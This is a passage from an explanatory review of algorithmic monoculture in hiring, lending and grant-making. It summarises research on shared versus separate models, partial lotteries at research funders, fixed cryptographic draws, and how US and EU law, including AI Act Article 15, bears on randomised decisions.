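Peng and Garg found a much larger effect with many firms. In their model, every applicant has a true value v that all firms care about, but each firm sees only v plus an error. If the firms share a model, they all see the same error for each applicant. If they use separate models, each firm draws its own error. Applicants have their own preferences among the firms, and there are fewer jobs than applicants. Peng and Garg look for a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have.

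In such a matching, every firm has the same pass mark, and an applicant gets a job if her highest score reaches it. An applicant's highest score usually overstates her value, but it does so by nearly the same amount for everyone, so the highest scores put most people in nearly the right order. Suppose values run from 0 to 100 and a firm's error is equally likely to be anything from −50 to +50. The standard deviation of one error is about 29 points, so a single score often puts a weaker applicant ahead of a stronger one. The most favourable of 25 errors averages +46, with a standard deviation of only about 4. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the chance of getting a job approaches 100% for applicants good enough to deserve one and zero for everybody else, whereas adding firms has no effect if they all share a model.

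Peng and Garg's model bears directly on Creel and Hellman's complaint. In it, sharing an algorithm doesn't increase the number of people shut out, but it does put well-qualified people at greater risk, because one bad score excludes them everywhere.

*Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that this result reverses if the errors have a long tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but still common enough to matter. Suppose each firm has a 1% chance of wildly overrating an applicant, by an amount that varies enormously. With five firms, about 5% of applicants are overrated at least once. With 500 firms, more than 99% are, and the jobs go to those who were overrated the most. As the number of firms grows, every applicant's chance of a job approaches the same value, whatever her merit. Averaging the scores would usually still identify the best applicants,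 but when firms hire separately, an applicant's highest score determines whether she gets a job.

Peng and Garg tested the theory with census data from Texas. They trained models to predict whether a person's income was above a threshold, giving each model a different pair of facts about the person. They then simulated five employers with 1,000 jobs each who wanted to hire high earners. In 47 of 50 sets of five models, the employers hired more high earners when each used a different model than when they all shared any one of the five. In California, using different models beat sharing any one of them in only 19 of 50 sets, although it beat the average result from sharing one in 44. Peng and Garg suggest that the errors in the California data may not have met their theorem's conditions.

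Applicants as a group did better under a shared model in all 50 Texan sets. An applicant who passes at one firm passes at all of them, so she can take the job she likes most, while with separate models her only offer may come from her tenth choice. Separate models protect a good applicant from one bad score, but they also favour people who can afford to apply more often, since each application is a new chance at a high score. This could be a serious drawback in college admissions. American students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App in 2021–22 were two and a half times as likely to have attended a private high school.

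### Independence, competition and pooling

Hedden and Raghavan raise three objections to the case for many models. The first is that real evaluators share some of their errors, as language models do. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive people and underrate people with foreign accents. In the example of the outstanding candidate, a correlation of only 0.2 between the two recruiters' errors raises the chance that both miss her from 25% to 30%, so they do no better than the shared model.

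The second objection is that firms can look for better information. If every competitor relies on one model, a firm that finds new information can hire good candidates whom the model ranks too low. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when each firm chooses its source of advice for its own benefit, the best possible outcome is worth at most twice as much to society as any outcome in which no firm wants to change its choice. This holds for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private advice, provided that each source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, however it ranks everyone else.

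The proof starts with the people whom firms would hire in the best outcome. If, in the actual outcome, at least half of their combined value belongs to people hired before the firm that would employ them in the best outcome takes its turn, then the actual total is at least half of the best total. Otherwise, more than half of the value belongs to people who are still available when that firm chooses. Each firm could then switch to the advice it would use in the best outcome and, on average, hire someone at least as good as the person it would have hired there. No firm wants to switch, so the firms must already be doing at least that well.

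Losses can get very close to this limit. Suppose there are many firms, two candidates are worth almost the same, and all the others are worth nothing. One ranking always puts the best candidate first but orders everyone else at random. Another puts both good candidates near the top. If every firm uses the first ranking, they will almost certainly hire only one of the two good candidates. They would hire both if they all switched to the second, but no firm can gain by switching alone.

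Hedden and Raghavan call the possible harm modest. That fits the small losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, but the theorem allows society to lose half the value, a factor of 2. Bias weakens the guarantee further. If the right order is sometimes only 80% as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises to a factor of about 2.6, and at 50% it rises to 5. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow with the number of firms. The theorem also assumes that no employee has negative value to a firm. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for employees who cost more than they produce, and in that case sharing a model can turn an overall gain into a loss. The comparison also covers only the advice that firms can get. If a dominant vendor left them with one option, the comparison would show no loss, however bad the vendor's model was.

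The third objection is that one model can pool the information from many. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each firm's estimate had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared firms that shared one estimate, firms that used separate estimates, and firms that all used the average of the separate estimates. Firms using the average made the best hires. Firms using separate estimates did almost as well, and firms sharing one estimate did worse than both by a wider margin. The ranking was the same whether firms hired one after another or all at once.

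Pooling does better because every decision uses all the information. Averaging the estimates of 25 firms reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a firm that uses only its own estimate. But somebody has to collect that information. One firm may give applicants a personality test while another looks at their social media, and a central vendor may not think it worthwhile to do both. If the separate judgments come from hiring managers, the vendor would have to ask every manager about every applicant, which defeats much of the purpose of the software.

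### Learning about options nobody tries

Separate models may also help society learn. Suppose people choose in turn between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, people stop choosing it and its record never recovers. When everyone sees the same record, this can happen to the whole population at once.

Hedden and Raghavan compare this with a population divided into k groups that share some early results and then see only their own records. They ask whether an observer who combined all the records at the end would identify the better option. If one group has probability p of getting permanently stuck on the worse option, all k get stuck with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.1, that is 10% for one group and 0.1% for three. If at least one group settles on each option, the observer eventually has plenty of evidence about both. Hedden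 and Raghavan prove that separate groups are more likely to reveal the better option if the process runs long enough, and their simulations of 1,000 choices showed the same advantage.

They consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared model. The benefit depends on somebody combining the records, since otherwise a stuck group will stay stuck. A shared model could also explore on purpose, like the hiring algorithm that gave a bonus to unfamiliar applicants. Platforms such as Google and Netflix already experiment with what they show people. Even a few users who ignore the recommendations can supply the missing evidence. But people looking for the best car don't want to buy a worse one to help later customers, so a vendor may explore less than would be best for society.

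Hiring forces some exploration, because firms that agree on the best candidate can't all employ her and most have to go further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this too, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Separate models still led to better hires than an equally good shared one, and an outside observer could learn more about the candidates. When the firms pooled their initial information in one model, they made much better hires than with separate models, and the observer learned about as much. The simulation assumes that every firm finds out how well every other firm's employees perform, which real firms rarely disclose.

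### Interviewing the same people

The claim that sharing a model doesn't affect the number of people hired depends on firms filling their jobs. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) shows how some jobs may go unfilled. In the paper's model, all firms see the same score for each applicant, her chance of passing an interview. Each firm can interview only a certain share of the applicants and makes an offer to everyone who passes. An applicant with several offers accepts one at random.

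Suppose two firms can each interview 20% of applicants and hire everyone who passes. Each applicant's score is their chance of passing, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and anyone who would pass one firm's interview would pass the other's. If both firms interview the top 20%, whose average score is 0.9, together they hire 18 of every 100 applicants. If they divide the top 40% between them, whose average score is 0.8, they hire 32 with the same number of interviews.

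The firms have a reason to divide the applicants this way. A firm has at most a 50% chance of hiring someone its rival also interviews, but a 60% chance of hiring an applicant with a score of 0.6 whom nobody else interviews. Baek and colleagues prove that firms always hire more people in total when each responds to the others' choices than when all interview the top scorers. When each firm can interview very few people, the improvement factor approaches the number of firms. A sensible firm might interview the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants but skip the second to avoid competition.

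To do this, firms need to know whom their rivals are interviewing. Baek and colleagues calculate that a firm might need hundreds of past cases in its own records to tell which of two groups of applicants is the better choice. They recommend that the platform tell firms how many others are pursuing each applicant. In their model, firms get only one round of interviews, so it probably overstates how many jobs stay empty. A real employer whose candidates all go elsewhere can interview more people, though the delay still hurts both employers and applicants.

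### When prices and capacity respond

Markets have other ways to spread demand. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 companies that used language models to choose among 20 trucking firms every day for 30 days. With one set of trucking firms, up to 38 of the 50 companies using GPT models chose the same firm on the first day. Claude and Gemini models also chose that firm most often.

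The popular firm couldn't carry all the loads, so many went to the companies' second or third choices. Its price also rose, and the models began to try cheaper firms with no customer ratings yet. These newcomers then earned ratings that reflected their reliability. Market concentration after 30 days varied widely from one set of trucking firms to another.

Ezaki and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the concentration. Showing how much capacity each trucking firm had left that day cut the concentration by a third and doubled the companies' surplus, the benefit they got from the service after paying for it. Neither dividing the companies among models from three vendors nor shuffling the order of the list had a clearly detectable effect, but with only five to ten runs per condition, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The simulation can't show what happens when a shared model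 picks a bad supplier, because a trucking firm's reliability affected only its ratings, not whether the goods arrived.

Baek and colleagues' remedy for hiring is similar, but it depends on firms using the information to make different choices from one another. People seem to do this better than language models. Ezaki and colleagues cite an experiment in which models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by diverging, while people in the same games varied theirs. Showing remaining capacity may avoid this problem, since a model can identify a full truck as a poor choice without having to predict what other models will do.

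### Training models that fail separately

A vendor could also give each client a different model. Cohen and colleagues asked how to train several accurate models from one dataset so that they rarely all fail the same person. The simplest method is to divide the data and train each model on its own part. The models' mistakes about any one applicant are then independent, like those of the three lenders in the earlier example. But with three models, each learns from a third of the data, so the vendor needs three times as much data to keep them as accurate as before.

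The other method trains every model on all the data but changes the random numbers used in training. It uses a "replicable" algorithm, which usually produces exactly the same model from different samples of people as long as the random numbers stay the same. Because changing the sample hardly affects the model, its mistakes about a particular person must come mostly from the random numbers, so a model trained with new ones may judge her correctly. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with this method, the probability that every model misjudges her falls exponentially as the vendor adds models.

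Neither method helps qualified people who are absent from the data, so the vendor needs more records to include them. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, about 690 random records reduce the chance of missing the group to one in a thousand, and doubling that number reduces the chance to one in a million. A vendor that knew which group was missing could look for its members directly.

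## When should a decision be randomised, and how?

An organisation can also vary its decisions by making some at random, without training several models. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that fairness often requires this when software allocates something scarce, such as jobs, medicines or places on a training scheme.

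### Claims and lotteries

Their argument rests on the philosopher John Broome's 1990 theory of fairness. For Broome, a person has a claim to a good when others owe it to her for reasons of fairness, because of her need, desert or merit. A claim is weaker than a right, which settles what must be done, but the person still has it after someone works out which allocation would do the most good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the one who goes without has an unmet claim.

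Broome thinks a lottery is the next best thing, because it gives each patient a chance of getting the kidney. He finds it implausible that, if equal claims call for equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should get no chance at all. He therefore favours a lottery that gives people with stronger claims better odds.

Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions: people with stronger claims must have a greater chance of being selected, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. A rule that always picks the highest scores breaks both, because everyone below the cutoff has the same zero chance, however strong their claim.

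They add that a model only estimates people's claims, often from little information. In one census dataset used for predicting income, the facts recorded about 95% of people matched those of both high earners and low earners. Early decisions can also affect later claims. If hospitals favour patients with a longer life expectancy, they favour people who have already had good care.

The argument applies only to goods that people compete for. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant separately.

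### The objection from merit

Hedden and Raghavan point out that Broome gives no argument for extending lotteries to unequal claims beyond finding the alternative implausible. Job candidates differ in merit, and perhaps fairness requires giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. They argue that this need not favour the same people every time, because receiving a good usually reduces a person's need for it, so someone else may have the strongest claim next time. This argument works better for food aid than for jobs, because a job usually makes a person better qualified for the next one.

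They also show that a lottery can be less fair than no lottery even if Broome is right. Suppose fairness requires a 90% chance for one candidate and 10% for another. Always choosing the first candidate is off by 10 percentage points, while tossing a fair coin is off by 40.

Jain and colleagues accept a related objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker. In their version, one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with treatment and another has a 1% chance, and it would seem very unfair if the second won a weighted lottery. They therefore suggest a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims, rejects those with the weakest, and draws lots only among those in between.

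Uncertainty about who has the most merit doesn't alone justify a lottery, so it doesn't answer the merit objection. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that if a funder can put a probability on every possibility, some deterministic choice always gives the best expected result. A lottery's expected result is an average of the expected results of the choices it could make, so it can't exceed the best of them.

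One argument for randomising applies when a funder can't say how likely each proposal is to be the best and wants to guard against the worst case. Suppose two proposals compete for one grant, and the funder knows only that either might be better. If it picks one itself, in the worst case it is certain to miss the better proposal. If it tosses a coin, it has an even chance of funding the better one, whichever that is. A funder with even a weak reason to think one proposal better may not be persuaded by this. It would need another reason for a lottery, such as fairness, learning about the people it usually rejects, or deterring applicants from gaming the score.

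### What a draw costs

Suppose a training scheme has one place left, and a model gives two applicants chances of 0.62 and 0.60 of completing the course. An even draw produces an average of (0.62 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.61 completions, so it loses 0.01 compared with choosing the first applicant. Over 1,000 such places, that is ten fewer completions. For two candidates,

cost of a draw = gap between them × chance that the weaker one wins

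An even draw between candidates at 0.90 and 0.30 would cost 0.30 per place, thirty times as much.

If the odds are proportional to the scores, the applicant at 0.62 wins 50.8% of the time and the average loss in score is still about 0.01. The average loss is also about 0.01 for Hooker's two patients, since the gap is 0.98 and the weaker patient wins one time in a hundred. But that low average can hide a result few people would defend, in which a patient who would almost certainly have survived loses the treatment to one who will almost certainly die.

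Weak candidates can also win by numbers. If one applicant with a score of 0.90 competes with twenty who score 0.30, and the odds are proportional to the scores, she wins only 13% of the time. The selected applicant's average chance of success falls from 0.90 to 0.38. A partial lottery avoids this by leaving out the twenty weaker applicants.

Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records. They assumed that there was enough help for a quarter of the people in the data, and that it should go to those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When they gave every place to the people with the highest predicted risk of this, 63.3% of the recipients were people the help was meant for, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. When they gave half the places this way and drew the other half by lottery from people on either side of the cutoff, the percentage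 fell by only 0.8 points.

Randomising may leave fewer people with nothing. If four employers use the same ranking and each interviews the top 25 of 100 applicants, 75 people get no interview. If each employer instead chose 25 at random, about 32 would get none. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, partial lotteries lowered expected success by about 2% but reduced the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20%, provided there were at least three decision-makers. Lotteries can have this benefit for interviews or small grants because one person can receive several. If the number of jobs is fixed, a lottery changes who gets them but not how many people go without.

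### Drawing among applicants the scores can't separate

The Swiss National Science Foundation has developed a careful way to decide who belongs in a draw. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe these steps:

1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6.
2. A statistical model separates the quality of the proposal from the strictness of each panel member and from random error.
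3. The model estimates each proposal's rank, along with a range that has a 50% chance of containing the true rank.
4. The foundation provisionally draws the funding line at the last proposal it can afford.
5. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and holds a lottery among the rest.

The scores need this treatment because panel members often disagree. In five panels that judged fellowships in 2020, agreement was between 0.31 and 0.50 on a measure with a maximum of 1. Heyard and colleagues cite an estimate that reliably detecting small differences would take 100 or more reviewers per proposal.

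Someone still has to choose how wide the range should be. The foundation used a 50% range for what Heyard and colleagues call political reasons, to keep the lottery small. A 95% range would put more proposals into the draw. An employer could adapt the method by retraining its model many times and drawing lots among applicants whose scores fall above the threshold in some versions and below it in others.

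A lottery of this kind replaces one sharp cutoff with two, one for entering the lottery and one for winning outright. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two grants. One proposal is certain to win, and two others each have an even chance of the second grant. If a reviewer gives a fourth proposal one more point, it enters the lottery, and its chance jumps from zero to a third. In data from the Swiss foundation and two computer science conferences, changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing designs.

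### Letting the odds rise with the score

To remove these jumps, Goldberg and colleagues propose a "clipped linear lottery". The funder multiplies every score by the same number, adds or subtracts a second number, and uses the result as the applicant's chance of being selected. Anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The funder chooses the second number so that the chances add up to the number of places.

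Suppose four applicants have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and there are two places. Doubling the scores and subtracting 0.6 gives −0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.2. Chances can't be below 0 or above 1, so they are set to 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, which add up to 2. If the second applicant's score rises to 0.45, the funder has to subtract 0.65 instead to keep the total at 2. Her chance rises to 0.25, the third applicant's falls to 0.75, and the other two stay the same.

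A large multiplier makes the lottery close to a fixed threshold, while a small one puts more people in the draw and gives them more similar odds. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss in quality is close to the minimum possible for any equally smooth rule. If a quarter of applicants win, the loss is at most a third larger than that minimum. The design also comes close to meeting Dwork and colleagues' condition of similar treatment.

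It assumes, however, that the scores can be compared as numbers. If one reviewer's 4 is another's 5, a funder may prefer a method like the Swiss one, which adjusts for each reviewer's strictness before comparing proposals.

### Reviewing some rejections at random

An organisation can also keep its rule fixed and use random selection only to check it. Suppose a lender's software rejects 10,000 people, and the lender picks 200 of them at random for a loan officer to review. If the officer finds that 30 of the 200 (15%) should have been accepted, the software probably wrongly rejected about 1,500 people in total. With a sample this small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000.

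Choosing cases for review at random matters because applicants who complain differ from those who don't. It also gives an applicant who would never think to appeal the same chance of a second look as one with a lawyer. But the review finds only mistakes that a loan officer can recognise. It can't show whether applicants below the cutoff would repay, because the lender can learn that only by lending to some of them.

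This design does little for fairness in the short run, since 9,800 of the 10,000 get no review. Its main value is that the lender can discover a consistent mistake and correct it for everyone.

### Drawing among equally accurate models

When equally accurate models disagree about a person, an organisation can use a lottery and base her odds on how many models select her. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on random halves of the Swiss data. They gave help to everyone whom all 11 models placed in the top quarter, then held a lottery for the remaining places. Someone whom eight models placed there had twice the weight in the lottery of someone whom four did.

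The table compares this with a lottery near the line that allocated the same share of places among the same number of people. The last three columns show the percentage of those selected who stayed unemployed for at least a year.

| Type of model | Places drawn by lottery | People in the lottery | No lottery | Lottery by disagreement | Lottery near the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
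| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9 | 61.5 | 58.9 |

Using disagreement led to a smaller loss in every row, and the difference was largest for decision trees, which vary a lot when retrained. But with decision trees, the lottery decided nearly three quarters of the places. An agency might reasonably look for a more stable model before accepting that much chance.

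The method can't help people whom all the models misjudge for the same reason. Jain and colleagues tried to reach them by flagging applicants unlike anyone in the training data and choosing among those applicants by lottery. This performed slightly worse than a lottery among applicants near the cutoff, and it affected only 1% to 3% of the places.

An agency also has to make the random choice separately for each person. If it picks one of the 11 models at random and uses it for everybody, each applicant had a chance before the pick, but the agency then applies a single fixed rule for as long as it keeps that model.

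### A draw that happens only once

Suppose a fund gives applicants near the cutoff a 50% chance and draws again whenever someone reapplies. A person who applies three times has an 87.5% chance of winning at least once. A persistent attacker eventually gets past a randomised classifier in much the same way. The fund can prevent this by using standard cryptographic tools to draw once for each person and keep that result if they reapply.

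Before applications open, the fund creates a secret key, which is a long random number. When someone applies, the fund's software uses a keyed hash function to turn the key, her verified identity number and the name of the funding round into a new number. This number looks random to anyone without the key but is always the same for the same inputs. The fund scales it to lie between 0 and 1 and accepts her if it is below her chance of winning. For example, she wins if her chance is 0.5 and her number is 0.37. If there is a fixed number of places and everyone in the draw has the same chance, the fund can instead accept the people with the lowest numbers.

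Nobody outside the fund can work out her number beforehand, but it will be 0.37 every time she applies in that round, and an auditor with the key can check every result. The policy is deterministic for the fund, even though it is a lottery for the applicant. The randomised classifiers that Geary and Gouk analyse instead draw again for every prediction.

The number used for the draw must depend on the applicant's identity, not on the text of her application. Otherwise, she could get a new draw by moving a comma.

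A fixed draw doesn't stop an applicant from gaming her score. If her number is 0.37 and her chance is 0.3, she loses, but she would win if she raised her chance to 0.4, whether by improving or by lying, so the fund still has to check what people tell it. A fixed draw also doesn't stop someone from applying through other people. An applicant who persuades four relatives to apply for the same project has five draws, and at even odds the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%.

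Staff are also a risk, because an employee who leaks the key makes every result predictable, and one who chooses the key could try many keys until a friend gets a low number. The fund can guard against this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the key in advance and combining the key with a number that nobody knows yet, such as the result of a later public lottery.

Fixing each applicant's random number also prolongs bad luck, because an unlucky applicant keeps the same number in later rounds. Including the name of the round when generating the numbers gives everyone a new one each time. Institutions also need different keys. Otherwise, an applicant with an unlucky number would lose at all of them, and a draw meant to spread opportunities would cause systemic rejection.

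### Partial lotteries in use

Research funders have the most experience with partial lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using one in 2013, and funders in Switzerland, Britain, Germany and elsewhere followed. Most set a minimum standard and draw among all the proposals that meet it. People score the proposals in these schemes, so the results show how lotteries work but not how well they would correct a machine-learning model.

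In 2022, the British Academy began a trial of partial randomisation for research grants of up to £10,000. Its Fellows check whether each application is good enough, and about 60% go into a random draw. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70%. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%.

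Most of that change seems to come from who applied. Asian and Asian British researchers' share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards stayed about two percentage points below it. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, also found a disproportionate rise in applications from this group. Attracting people who would not otherwise have applied may be a benefit in itself, but it makes grants harder to win. In the 2025–26 round, 19% of more than 1,200 applications succeeded, according to the British Academy.

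An analysis by NERC (2025), which funds environmental research in Britain, found a smaller effect. Since 2023 its scheme has funded the very best proposals directly and has been able to choose among the next tier by lottery. White applicants, men and people who declared no disability did better both before and after the change. The gaps were smaller afterwards, but chance could explain the difference. The draw also happened to favour the disadvantaged groups. It left a gap of about 9 percentage points between white applicants and others, whereas a more typical draw would have left about 12.

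NERC explains that a partial lottery can't correct bias in the scores that decide who enters it. Even a draw among all the fundable proposals would have done little to close the gaps between groups. A lottery in hiring would have the same limit if the model scoring applicants underrated a group, because many people in that group would never reach the draw.

A German funder held a lottery among applicants first and sent only the winners' proposals to reviewers. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports 10% more submissions from women and 23% more funded projects led by women than under an earlier procedure, at an estimated 68% lower cost than ordinary peer review. Reviewers can't favour or reject anyone before such a draw, but the draw eliminates excellent proposals that nobody has read. The figures for women compare two periods, so other changes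 may have contributed to the increases.

The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) concludes from its own trials and simulations that there is not yet enough evidence to call partial randomisation highly effective. The unit also tested whether collecting more scores would make them more reliable. Increasing the number of reviewers per proposal from three to nine raised the measure of agreement from 0.4 to 0.7. A funder that can recruit that many reviewers may need to randomise fewer decisions. Where that isn't possible, a lottery at least spares the panel long arguments about proposals it can't tell apart.

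Lotteries can also help funders learn whether their money makes a difference. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used the New Zealand draw as a randomised trial and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners and losers had all met the same standard, so the comparison avoids the usual problem that funders pick the people most likely to succeed. But with so few researchers, the trial could detect only a large effect.

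### Reasons, equal treatment and Article 15

Laws that require reasons for decisions make some lotteries difficult to run. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires these to be the principal reasons, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The regulation was not written with lotteries in mind. If a lender draws among applicants near its threshold, an honest notice would have to explain what kept the applicant from being accepted outright, such as high debts, and also say that she lost a draw. Mentioning only her debts would be misleading, because someone with the same debts may have got the loan. The lender would therefore need to record the odds and the result.

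Equal treatment law mainly restricts the reasons for treating people differently. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from rejecting someone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A lottery that ignores these characteristics does not itself break that rule, but changing the odds to favour one race or sex could. The act also restricts practices that disproportionately exclude a group unless they are job-related and necessary for the business. An employer therefore has to examine who gets into the lottery as well as who wins.

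Some laws nearly codify the merit objection. Article 33 of Germany's constitution makes eligibility for public office depend on aptitude, qualifications and professional achievement. A public employer could more easily defend a draw between two equally qualified candidates than a weighted lottery that sometimes picks a clearly weaker one.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, but this does not rule out all randomness. Under Article 15, they must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. "Those respects" are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the wording does not require a system to give the same person the same answer twice.

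A hiring system that includes a lottery can still be consistently accurate. It might give two identical applicants different results, yet be right about 80% of applicants in both its first and third years. A deterministic model always gives identical applications the same answer, but its performance is inconsistent if its accuracy falls from 80% to 65% as the job market changes.

Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". That could cover a language model whose verdict changes with the number of other users on the server. A documented lottery is easier to defend, because the variation is part of the design. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. It would make sense to measure accuracy with the lottery included, since the lottery may lower it.

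These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.
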